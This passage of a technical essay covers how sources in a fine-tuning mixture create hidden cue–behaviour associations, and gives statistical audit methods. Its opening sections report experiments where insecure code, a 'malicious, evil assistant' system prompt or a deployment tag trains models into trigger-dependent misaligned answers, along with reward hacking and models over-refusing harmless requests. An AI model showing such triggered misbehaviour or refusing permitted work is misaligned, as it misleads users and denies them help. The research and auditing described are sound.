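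GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of ordinary questions. When the insecure code was mixed with chats, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent, even with 90 per cent insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 31.2 and 43.3 per cent. Under this prompt, misalignment generally rose with the share of insecure code, but not for every question. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o a single wish, misaligned answers became less common over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose. This difference held across six training runs for each of three mixtures.

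In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, adding general instruction data diluted the effect of risky financial advice only when nothing in the prompts marked the bad examples. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of this advice made 19 to 25 per cent of its answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 general examples reduced this to between 3.4 and 6.4 per cent, about the same as for the untrained model. In another version, the financial examples all had the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the general ones didn't. The model then gave misaligned answers at least 49 per cent of the time with that prompt and at most 5.4 per cent of the time without it. A made-up deployment tag on 6,000 financial examples also produced rates of about 40 per cent, so the prompt's meaning is not essential.

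### From planted cues to ordinary mixtures

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately chose the cue (the name, the patch or the tag) and made it coincide perfectly with the trait. Nobody does this in an ordinary mixture, but a source often has a fixed template or system prompt that can act as a cue in the same way. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested training prompts that had nothing to do with the traits in the data, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In several of its seven set-ups, training with some of these prompts partly or fully suppressed a trait when the prompt was absent at test time. In a set-up with Spanish and capital letters, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more widely. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

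In Tülu 3's mathematics data, adding sources can create an association between LaTeX and sympy. Suppose a developer trained only on NuminaMath. Under the assumptions used earlier, LaTeX and sympy are unrelated within that source, so the model would learn to use sympy for mathematics in general. Adding the other mathematics sources makes sympy rarer overall, but LaTeX now predicts it. A developer who checked one of the added sources for sympy would find none, yet its absence there helps create the association. Retraining Tülu 3 without those sources would show how much they contribute.

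The effect differs from the one in the German experiment because NuminaMath alone teaches the model to use sympy. Adding the other sources makes that behaviour depend on formatting. This kind of change is probably more common in practice than an entirely new behaviour, and an evaluation that measures only how often the model uses sympy would count it as an improvement.

The effect also depends on which source the developer adds. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate under the grading prompt was 15.7 per cent when the clean examples were similar tasks and 9.7 per cent when they came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. With GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 6.0 per cent, no higher than without clean data. General instructions alone did not bring out German answers. A second dataset for the same task in a different format is therefore the most likely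 to cause trouble, and developers routinely add such datasets, as Ai2 did for mathematics.

Clarke and colleagues also warn about training on the output of several specialised models. If one of them has an unwanted trait, the new model could learn to associate that trait with that model's subject area, because the output of the others covers different subjects without the trait. Traits that pass through invisible signals would probably require a shared starting model, but visible mannerisms would not.

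### Added examples that weaken a link

New examples weaken the association if they pair the cue with the correct response. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to refuse harmful requests and then refuse harmless ones too. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents contains wording that would be harmless elsewhere, and a model trained to refuse the request can associate that wording with refusal. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest, which turned this example into a request to open the cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

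They then compared two sets of harmless examples to train on alongside the refusals. One had about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The other had only 248 examples, which were based on the rewritten requests and paired with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the Llama model refused.

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With the 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
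| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Requests for database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| General user questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

The improvement came with a rise in the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent on one test. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that may miss some. Still, 248 examples did much better than a set almost 90 times as large, so matching the wording seems to matter more than the number of examples.

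The regression also explains this result. Let $a$ now be the weight on harmful intent and $b$ the weight on the harmless wording. Each rewritten request has the wording without the harm, so $m$ of them add the term $m\,b^2$ in place of $m\,a^2$. With $n=10$, $\lambda=1$ and $m=100$, the weight on the wording falls from 0.48 to 0.01, while the weight on harmful intent rises to 0.90. So before calling a new source harmless, a developer needs to know whether its examples contain the suspect cue and, if so, which response they pair with it.

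### Why auditing sources one at a time is not enough

Sources don't always interact strongly. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, did 751 fine-tuning runs, most of them on eight types of question written from one collection of neuroscience papers. They split a fixed number of examples between some of the types and tested the model on another type. In three settings, a formula that adds up a separate effect for each source explained 77, 75 and 56 per cent of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures. Allowing for interactions between every pair of sources raised the first two figures to 84 and 85 per cent but lowered the third to 52 per cent.

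Individual sources could still lower scores substantially. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent on questions that require several steps of reasoning, and training on all seven other types raised this only to 22 per cent. Dropping three of these types, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34 per cent. Similarity is a poor guide to such effects. Krishna, Chang and Lee (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found that a dataset's typical response length and balance of classes explained its effect on other tasks better than its surface similarity to them did.

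These studies measure average skill, and assuming that the effects of different sources mostly add up is a useful approximation for that. A behaviour that appears only when a cue is present would barely change the average. The experiments on cues are therefore better evidence about unintended associations, as is the finding that the rest of CoCoNot made its 250 invention rejections more damaging. In the German experiment, a reviewer who read the 5,000 lists for Michael would see only integers, and a test of a model trained on them alone would find no German answers. The 100,000 clean lists would also pass both checks. German answers appear only when a model trains on both sets and the test prompt contains the right name.

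Retraining on the full mixture with and without the suspect source would test for the association directly, but it takes a lot of compute. A team can run a smaller test modeled on these experiments. It has the base model answer similar prompts that lack the source's distinctive formatting, mixes those answers with a sample from the source, and fine-tunes a small model on the result. It then compares the model's answers to unrelated questions with and without the formatting. Trying several proportions helps, since the effect is often strongest at intermediate ones. In the reward-hacking experiment, 970 training examples were enough to reveal the problem. The number-list experiment needed far more examples, and Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 lists for Michael among 100,000 clean ones, beginning to answer in German only at about 500.

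## Measuring features and checking whether sources overlap

Many useful checks on a mixture are counts, so a team can run them before training even a small language model. The team needs to count how often each surface feature and each response type occurs in each source, and how often they occur together. Unlike a hospital database, which has columns for age, sex and treatment, a fine-tuning dataset has only text. The team therefore has to decide what to record and label each example, and any mistakes at this stage affect every later number.

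### Turning text into variables

The easiest method is to search for strings. A script can search 940,000 prompts for "elucidate" or a dollar sign within minutes, and two teams that run it will get the same counts. But it finds only the exact strings it is given. The earlier count of LaTeX prompts probably missed formulas marked with backslashes, and a search for "elucidate" misses every other formal word. Counting every word avoids having to choose search terms in advance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues did this in *Competency Problems* (2021) for SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, and tested all 28,000 words in its vocabulary against the three labels.

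Part-of-speech patterns capture phrasing better than single words do. Shaib calls a syntactic template spuriously predictive in a subject area if it is significantly more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole. An audit can apply the same rule to sources. Part-of-speech tags are useful for finding question templates because sentences like "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Oslo situated?" get the same tags. However, "explain" and "elucidate" also get the same tag, so this method can't detect formal vocabulary. Taggers for ordinary prose are also likely to make mistakes on code and formulas, which come mostly from a few sources.

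A language model can label properties that are hard to define by strings or tags, such as whether a prompt is formal or a reply pushes back. The free descriptions that Murray and colleagues used in TURF are good for finding ideas but awkward for counting, since a prompt can contain LaTeX even if LaTeX isn't among the ten items listed for it. Counts are more reliable when the model answers the same yes-or-no questions about every example, but this method misses cues the team didn't think to ask about.

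Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used one that Goodfire had trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, with descriptions for 61,521 features. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one token, so passing each text through the model once fills in all 61,521 columns. To find features that occur together unusually often, the researchers computed the normalised pointwise mutual information of each pair:

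$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. The researchers kept pairs with a high score and dissimilar descriptions, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test this search, they added ten generated texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The search recovered the patterns. The researchers also gave the same texts to a language model in ten different orders, and it found the patterns in only some of those orders.

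This method can find only features that the autoencoder learned, and Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones, which makes this autoencoder a poor choice for auditing refusals. Goodfire's interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens, too few for many reasoning traces. Long texts also tend to activate more features, so two features may occur together only because both are common in long answers. A strict cut-off can also hide a real problem. The LaTeX and sympy counts in the earlier table give a score of 0.46, which is below the cut-off of 0.6 that the researchers used when they checked the method on internet comments and on the Pile, a large collection of text for pretraining.

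The results on the Pile show why it is useful to look at sources. One pair linked question-and-answer features to software, and another linked biographies to category labels. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first pair came from Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia, both major sources of the Pile. The search had no access to source labels, but the associations it found reflected the mix of sources in the pool.

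These methods work best together. Autoencoder features or free descriptions can suggest candidates, and the team can then turn each candidate into a string rule or a fixed question and count how often it appears in each source.

### Labelling errors that depend on the source

Random labelling errors weaken an association, while systematic ones can push it in either direction, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. High accuracy is no protection against systematic errors. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0, and compared three labellers:

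| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers gave the worse estimates, and they erred in opposite directions.

If a labeller's errors depend on the source, an audit of a mixture can show differences between sources that do not exist. Suppose a coding source and a chat source are the same size, and 20 per cent of the prompts in each are formal. The labeller mistakes technical terms for formality and marks 15 per cent of the plain coding prompts as formal, but makes no other errors. It labels 94 per cent of all prompts correctly, yet the audit would put the share of formal prompts at 32 per cent for coding and 20 per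 cent for chat.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than invented ones. The choice of prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk, so careful prompting would not have helped much. Error rates were highest, approaching 70 per cent, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The risk is lower for large imbalances, which are mainly what an audit of a mixture looks for. Newer models probably also make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could still depend on the source.

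People can check the labels with fairly little work. In the same study, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, while combining human and model labels without a correction led to 30 to 40 per cent. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. For a mixture, people could label about a hundred examples from each source without knowing where each came from, and the team could compare the model's error rates across sources. The model should label each prompt without seeing the response, since a response full of code may make the request look more technical than it is.

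### Testing thousands of pairs

With 61,521 features for prompts and the same number for responses, there are about 3.8 billion pairs to test. If no pair were truly associated, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 189 million.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues used it with an overall level of 1 per cent, so a word needed a p-value below about 0.0000004 to count as an artefact. False-discovery control is less strict and suits an audit better, because a person will review the results anyway. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

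$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

It then reports the first $k$ pairs. If the tests are independent, at most a fraction $q$ of the reported pairs are false on average. With $q = 0.05$, a reviewer who has 200 reported pairs to read can expect at most about ten false ones.

In a large mixture, however, chance is the smaller problem. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who has a slight bias against using a certain word with one of two labels, and who discards such an example with probability $r$. Among the remaining examples with the word, the other label has a share of $1/(2-r)$. For $r = 0.1$ this is 52.6 per cent, where an unbiased writer would give 50. The test statistic is

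$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $p_0$ the share without bias and $n$ the number of times the word occurs. With 100 occurrences, $z$ is about 0.5 and the bias is undetectable. With 10,000 it is 5.3, which is significant even after the Bonferroni correction. The writer's bias has not changed, but a larger dataset makes more such biases detectable.

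Mild imbalances can still affect a model. In SNLI, the words with the strongest statistical evidence of an association with a label included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, the words with strong evidence raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with weak evidence did. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

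Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious because no single word should determine a label. This is too strict for a mixture, in which the word "Python" ought to make code more likely. The p-values are also too small if a builder filled in the same template 5,000 times, because the test counts each copy as separate evidence even though the builder made only one decision. It therefore makes sense to use significance tests only to discard pairs whose association could easily be due to chance, and to rank the rest by the size of the association.

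### Comparing sources without training a language model

The basic tool is a cross-tabulation of source, feature and response type, like the earlier table for NuminaMath. A large mixture produces too many tables to read, so a few summary numbers help find the ones to inspect.

The *standardised mean difference* measures how unevenly a feature is spread. For a feature that occurs in a share $p_1$ of one source's prompts and a share $p_2$ of the others, it is

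$$d = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}}.$$

In *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, Austin (2009) recommends this measure for checking whether treated and untreated patients are comparable. In an example comparing heart-attack patients with and without a statin prescription, the largest difference fell from 0.91 to 0.03 after matching. Some researchers consider anything above 0.1 a meaningful imbalance, but Austin notes that there is no consensus and that the right threshold probably depends on how strongly the characteristic predicts the outcome.

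Unlike a p-value, the standardised difference does not depend on sample size. This matters when a team removes examples to balance a mixture, because a difference may stop being statistically significant only because there is less data. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* gives this reason against using significance tests to check balance, but found that they were still the most common check in 894 medical papers.

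The table applies the measure to two cues in Tülu 3 and one made-up case.

| Feature | Share in one source | Share elsewhere | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, NuminaMath against other mathematics sources | 23% | 0.07% | 0.77 |
| "Elucidate", CodeAlpaca against the rest of the mixture | 1.6% | 0.04% | 0.17 |
| A question template in 400 of a source's 100,000 prompts | 0.4% | 0 | 0.09 |

LaTeX is far above the threshold, but the made-up template would fall below it, even though anyone who saw the template would know its source. The 250 invention questions in CoCoNot were enough to make Tülu 3 deny true claims, so 400 examples are too many to ignore. For rare features, a better warning sign is the share of occurrences that come from a single source, which is 85 per cent for "elucidate" and 100 per cent for the template.

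Conditional entropy measures how much the source reveals about the response type. In bits, it is

$$H(R \mid S) = -\sum_s P(s) \sum_r P(r \mid s)\,\log_2 P(r \mid s).$$

Under the earlier assumptions about Tülu 3's mathematics data, the uncertainty about whether a response uses sympy is 0.54 bits when the source is unknown and 0.18 bits when it is known, a reduction of two thirds. The reverse quantity, $H(S \mid R)$, can be used to detect *nesting*, an extreme lack of overlap in which a response type occurs in only one source. It is zero if every response type is nested. Because it averages over response types, it can be well above zero even when one type is nested, so it helps to compute the entropy for each type separately.

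A *provenance-only baseline* expresses the same information as a prediction score by predicting the response type from the source label alone. For sympy, it would predict "yes" for all NuminaMath examples and "no" for the rest, and be right 93 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would be right 88 per cent of the time, so accuracy makes the source look less informative than it is. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on responses with sympy and the accuracy on those without, shows the difference better. The baseline scores 96 per cent on this measure, and always answering "no" scores 50 per cent.

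A fine-tuned model isn't given the source label, so these numbers matter only if the source can be predicted from the prompt. A team can test this by training a small classifier to make that prediction. The classifier's output resembles the propensity score in medicine, which is a patient's probability of getting a treatment given their characteristics. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* recommends comparing the distributions of these scores to find groups of patients with no counterpart. In a mixture, the equivalent warning sign is a classifier that is nearly certain about the source of almost every prompt. But Austin considers such comparisons uninformative about whether individual characteristics are balanced, so they can't replace the feature-by-feature check.

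A high score is also easy to overinterpret. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) illustrates the problem with the question of whether rude emails get slower replies. If researchers adjust for the whole text, there is no overlap, because the text determines whether an email is rude. Similarly, a classifier may recognise a coding source only because its prompts are about code, which is harmless.

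Gui and Veitch keep only the parts of the text that matter for the outcome. A model predicts the reply time for each email twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and these two predictions replace the text. The researchers can then check whether polite and rude emails both occur at similar values. For a mixture, a team could estimate how likely each request is to call for code, and check whether formal and plain prompts both occur at each level. A simpler option is to test the source classifier on one kind of task at a time. If it can tell NuminaMath's school word problems from those in OpenMathInstruct 2, the sources differ in something other than the type of task.

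### An audit of pooled mouse skulls

The closest worked example of such an audit is *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026), which used 5,814 scans of mouse skulls that a public database had pooled from 23 studies. Schuler and Schuler trained one neural network to distinguish mutant mice from controls and another to identify which of 16 genes or genetic elements was altered. Using only the images, the networks scored 0.872 and 0.848 on test scans drawn at random from the same pool.

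Even the gene network's mistakes seemed to make biological sense. Of its 20 errors, six mixed up members of one gene family, and five mixed up three labels linked to a single regulatory region. A researcher could easily have taken this as evidence that the network had learned subtle features of anatomy.

The records of where the scans came from suggest a simpler explanation. Each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study, and six of them were the only label in their study. Knowing the study reduced the uncertainty about the label from 3.86 to 1.21 bits. A simple classifier given the study, strain, sex and other recorded details, but no images, scored 0.720. A classifier given only the study scored 0.874 at distinguishing mutants from controls, about the same as the neural network's 0.872.

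The study was informative because 78 per cent of the controls came from four surveys of natural variation that included no mutants, so any feature that identified one of these surveys also identified a control. In the test set, the network misclassified 7 of 158 controls from these surveys as mutants, compared with 36 of 53 controls from studies that also supplied mutants. Its specificity, the share of controls it classifies correctly, was 0.80 overall but 0.32 in the studies with both groups. Adding a source that contains only refusals to a fine-tuning mixture creates the same problem, because a model can learn to recognise the source instead of the harmful requests.

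The gene network also tended to confuse labels from the same study. Eighteen of its 20 errors were between labels that shared a study and mouse strain, compared with about two if the errors had been random. Biologists often examine related genes in one study, so a network that relies on differences between studies will make mistakes that look biologically meaningful. A traditional classifier based on 94 skull landmarks showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the pooled data caused the errors, rather than the neural network.

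Some real signal may remain. Schuler and Schuler selected 924 scans from seven studies so that each combination of study, strain and life phase had equal numbers of mutants and controls, with the sexes also balanced. On these scans, the recorded details did not predict which animals were mutants. A retrained network reached an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.63 to 0.65 on studies left out of its training. The higher figure may partly reflect differences between scanners, because the database doesn't record which of three machines made each scan. Similarly, a mixture's records may include each example's source dataset but not the model that wrote the response.

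Schuler and Schuler turned their audit into six diagnostics, of which the first two need no trained model.

| Diagnostic | What it examines | Possible before training? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label–source nesting | How labels are distributed across sources and other recorded details | Yes |
| 2. Provenance-only baseline | How well these details predict the label by themselves | Yes |
| 3. Within-source evaluation | The model's performance when all examples come from the same source | No |
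| 4. Own-source concentration | How much probability the model gives to labels from the example's own source, and how many errors cross sources | No |
| 5. Error-pattern check | Whether the errors simply follow the labels available in each source | No |
| 6. Cross-partition consistency | Whether errors on particular labels recur in both the validation and test sets | No |

The sixth matters most when labels have few examples. On the test set, the network often mistook one of the three Sprouty genes for the other two, but on the validation set it made this mistake with a different gene. A team can run a counterpart of the third before training by measuring the association between feature and response within each source.

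Schuler and Schuler acknowledge that none of these checks is new, and their contribution is to combine them in a sensible order. Tabulation comes first because other tests for confounding shuffle the labels within a source, which requires more than one label, or resample the sources of each label, which requires more than one source. Schuler and Schuler also urge curators to publish such a table with every pooled dataset. People who build fine-tuning mixtures could do this easily if they kept a record of each example's source when merging the data.

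But their example is extreme because every gene label was nested in a single study. It doesn't show how sensitive the checks are to partial nesting, which is probably more common in fine-tuning mixtures. The diagnostics also have no threshold for when confounding is too strong to ignore. And the gene labels already existed, whereas a team with a fine-tuning mixture has to define its response types first and could miss a problem by defining them badly.

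### How to read an empty cell

A cross-tabulation of a mixture will contain zeros, and more data would eventually fill only some of them. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish combinations that cannot occur in a population, which would stay empty, from those that could occur but happen to be missing from the sample. In their example, all 15 people in one group received a treatment. Perhaps such people always receive it, or perhaps 1 per cent do not and the sample includes none of them. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because even if 1 per cent do not receive it, a group of 15 would all receive the treatment 86 per cent of the time.

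The builders of a mixture often know why a source lacks certain kinds of examples. CoCoNot has no invention questions with a plain answer because of what its builders wanted to teach, so more questions written for the same purpose would not fill the gap.

Reweighting can't fill an empty cell either, because it multiplies the number of examples in the cell by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero. The inverse weights that epidemiologists use are one divided by the share of a group that received a given treatment, so they are undefined here, where that share is zero. The team has to write new examples, such as questions about things the person did invent, with answers that give the date.

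A statistical model can estimate a value for an empty cell only by adding an assumption. Zivich and colleagues show that a logistic regression can do this by assuming that two characteristics act independently. A random forest, which is more flexible, gave a usable estimate when each final group had to contain at least ten people, but could return zero when the minimum was five. A fine-tuned language model also has to respond to prompts from the empty cell, but nobody chose the assumptions that its response depends on.

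Another option is to limit the audit to sources that contain both values of a feature. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that in observational studies this restriction changes the question, because the answer then applies only where the groups overlap. A restricted audit might find no link between LaTeX and sympy, but that result would not cover sources that never use LaTeX.

Nearly empty cells need almost as much care as empty ones. In the earlier table, only 189 prompts with LaTeX come from mathematics sources other than NuminaMath. Reweighting those sources to match NuminaMath's 23 per cent LaTeX would mean counting each of the 189 prompts about 330 times, and the model might memorise them.

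A team should also decide which cells matter before it starts counting. Twenty yes-or-no features define 1,048,576 combinations, which is more than the number of examples in Tülu 3's mixture, so even a well-designed mixture of that size would have some empty cells. The team should check the cells where the developers want a particular behaviour, such as formal requests for prose or harmless questions that look like harmful ones. It should look for them in the whole mixture as well as in each source, since another dataset may contain the missing examples. Those examples may still differ in other ways. If the plain answers to invention questions all came from long conversations, for instance, a model could still learn to deny the premise whenever the question stands alone.

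## Comparing associations within sources and across them

A cross-tabulation shows how often a feature and a response type occur together, but not whether the link exists within the sources or comes from mixing them. The simplest test is to estimate the link in the whole mixture and within each source, then investigate any pair of feature and response type whose pooled and within-source estimates differ greatly. Epidemiologists have made this comparison since 1959, when Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to combine results from separate groups of patients.

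### The Mantel–Haenszel risk difference

Suppose source $s$ has $n_{1s}$ prompts with the feature and $n_{0s}$ without it, or $n_s$ in total. Within that source, the link is the difference in response rates,

$$\delta_s = P(R \mid F, s) - P(R \mid \neg F, s),$$

and the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference is a weighted average over sources:

$$\delta_{MH} = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,\delta_s}{\sum_s w_s}, \qquad w_s = \frac{n_{1s}\,n_{0s}}{n_s}.$$

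A source gets a large weight if it has many prompts with the feature and many without it, and no weight if all or none of its prompts have the feature.

In the LaTeX example, NuminaMath has a weight of 11,334 and the other mathematics sources together have 189. The difference in sympy use between LaTeX prompts and other prompts is zero in both, so the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is also zero, compared with a 54-point gap in the pool. This result follows from the earlier assumption that LaTeX and sympy are independent within NuminaMath. Anyone with Ai2's data could replace that assumption with a count, with a margin of error of only about one percentage point. In the earlier alternative version, where NuminaMath's LaTeX prompts get sympy less often than its other prompts, the estimate is −19 points, while the pool shows a gap of nearly 40 points in the other direction.

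NuminaMath supplies over 98 per cent of the weight, so this estimate provides almost no information about the other sources. A team should therefore list the weights next to the result.

Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024) show in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* that the method estimates a weighted average of the differences in each group, even when those differences vary. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) repeats this point. Statisticians had traditionally assumed that the method requires the same difference in every group. Qiu, Qian and colleagues also prove that under reasonable conditions it estimates the average effect of a treatment, but this proof relies on randomisation, which a mixture lacks. They concede that the weighted average can be hard to interpret, since there is no clinical reason to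 choose these particular weights.

A within-source estimate gives no weight to a source in which the feature never varies. For example, a coding source in which every prompt is formal gets no weight, although it may be the main reason a model associates formality with code. The estimate is therefore incomplete without the share of the feature's occurrences that come from sources with no weight.

### Logistic regression with source terms

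Logistic regression can examine several features at once, such as LaTeX, prompt length and formal vocabulary. With a single feature, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(R_i = 1)}{1 - P(R_i = 1)} = \alpha_{s(i)} + \beta F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{s(i)}$ is a separate baseline for the source of that prompt. The coefficient $\beta$ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. In the LaTeX table, a regression with one baseline for all sources gives $\beta = 2.8$, which means that LaTeX multiplies the odds of sympy by 16. With a baseline for each source, $\beta$ is zero.

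If a source never uses sympy, its baseline goes to minus infinity and it contributes nothing to $\beta$. Some software then fails to converge, so a team should look for such sources before fitting the model.

Odds ratios can also change without any confounding, as Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*. Suppose two sources are the same size and half of the prompts in each are formal, so source does not confound the comparison. In one source, formal prompts get code 90 per cent of the time and plain prompts 50 per cent. In the other, the rates are 50 and 10 per cent. The odds ratio is 9 in each source but 5.4 in the pool, while the risk difference is 40 points in all three. If the two regressions disagree, it is worth checking the risk differences before attributing the disagreement to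 confounding by source.

### Separating within-trial from across-trial information

Medical researchers who combine patient records from several trials have studied a closely related problem. Each trial assigns treatment at random, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a trial is fair. But age is not randomised, and researchers often want to know whether a treatment works better in older patients. If the trials with older patients also used a higher dose, age may appear to improve the treatment's effect in the pooled records when the dose is responsible. This is *aggregation bias*, also called ecological bias. Nothing is randomised in a mixture, so the same bias can affect even the simple link between a feature and a response.

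Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, demonstrate the problem with trials of a programme that sent stroke patients home early with support. They asked whether it shortened hospital stays more for patients who had a carer:

- Across trials, the benefit was smaller where more patients had carers ($p < 0.001$).
- When they pooled patients with carers and patients without and compared the two groups, the programme saved 2.2 fewer days for those with carers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.
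- When they made the comparison inside each trial and then averaged, it saved 6.6 more days for those with carers, with a 95 per cent interval from 13.7 more to 0.7 fewer.

The last analysis excludes a large trial in Montreal in which every patient had a carer. Fisher and colleagues recommend this analysis because it compares patients within the same trial, and they call the other two "daft" and "deluded". Of the 82 published meta-analyses they reviewed, only two clearly used the recommended method.

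The separation can also be made within a single regression. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models*, do this for trials that measure the time until an event. A simplified version for a mixture has four steps:

1. For each source, calculate the share $p_s$ of prompts that have the feature.
2. Subtract this share from each prompt's value. In NuminaMath, where the share is 0.23, a prompt with LaTeX gets $1 - 0.23 = 0.77$ and one without gets $-0.23$.
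3. Regress the response on both the centred value and the share:

$$R_i = \alpha + \beta_W\,(F_i - p_{s(i)}) + \beta_A\,p_{s(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

4. Compare the within-source coefficient $\beta_W$ with the across-source coefficient $\beta_A$.

The centred values add up to zero in every source, so they are uncorrelated with the shares and the two coefficients don't contaminate each other. If a team instead regresses the response on $F_i$ alone, it gets a blend,

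$$\beta_T = \rho\,\beta_A + (1 - \rho)\,\beta_W,$$

where $\rho$ is the proportion of the feature's variance that lies between sources.

For the LaTeX table, $\beta_W$ is zero, $\beta_A$ is 2.83 and $\rho$ is 0.19, which gives $\beta_T = 0.54$, the 54-point gap in the pool. The value of $\beta_A$ describes sources, and means that a source with 10 percentage points more LaTeX has 28 points more sympy. It can't describe individual prompts, because adding LaTeX to a prompt can't raise a probability by 283 percentage points. The line fits perfectly because there are only two groups of sources, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

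Hua and colleagues applied this separation to five epilepsy trials. When they combined within-trial and across-trial information, the relative effect of the treatments appeared to depend on the patient's age (coefficient −0.011, p = 0.004). When they used only within-trial information, the estimate was smaller and less certain (coefficient −0.007, p = 0.22), so the data no longer supported choosing a drug by age.

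Testing whether one feature's effect depends on another takes more than a separate baseline for each source. Siegel and colleagues simulated five trials of 100,000 patients each, in which antibodies didn't affect how well a treatment worked. Trials with more antibody-positive patients had weaker treatments. A regression with a baseline for each trial still estimated that the treatment worked better in patients without antibodies, because it assumed a single treatment effect for all trials. *Estimating interactions and subgroup‐specific treatment effects in meta‐analysis without aggregation bias* gives a similar warning. A team that wants to know whether LaTeX matters more in long prompts should let the effects of both LaTeX and length differ between sources.

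Researchers disagree about how often this bias matters. *Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis* reports simulations in which leaving out the centring did not bias its models. In the COVID-19 trials that Siegel and colleagues analysed, the merged and separated estimates were almost identical, at 1.18 and 1.19. They suggest fitting both versions and keeping the simpler one if the results are similar, partly because a real difference can be harder to detect using only within-trial information. The bias can be large only if the groups differ greatly in how common the feature is, and sources in a mixture probably differ more than trials of similar treatments do. A large mixture also has enough examples that the loss of precision doesn't matter for common features, though it does for a template that occurs 250 times.

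### Sources that disagree with one another

Strong links in opposite directions can average to zero across sources. Suppose two sources have 10,000 prompts each, half of them formal. In one, formal prompts get code 60 per cent of the time and plain prompts 40 per cent, and in the other the rates are reversed. Both the pooled difference and the Mantel–Haenszel estimate are zero, so comparing them does not reveal the links. But a model that can recognise the source from other clues in the prompt could learn both.

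Meta-analysts check for such disagreement with Cochran's $Q$, which adds up the squared distances of the individual estimates from their average after dividing each by its variance $v_s$:

$$Q = \sum_s \frac{(\delta_s - \bar\delta)^2}{v_s}, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q - (k - 1)}{Q}.$$

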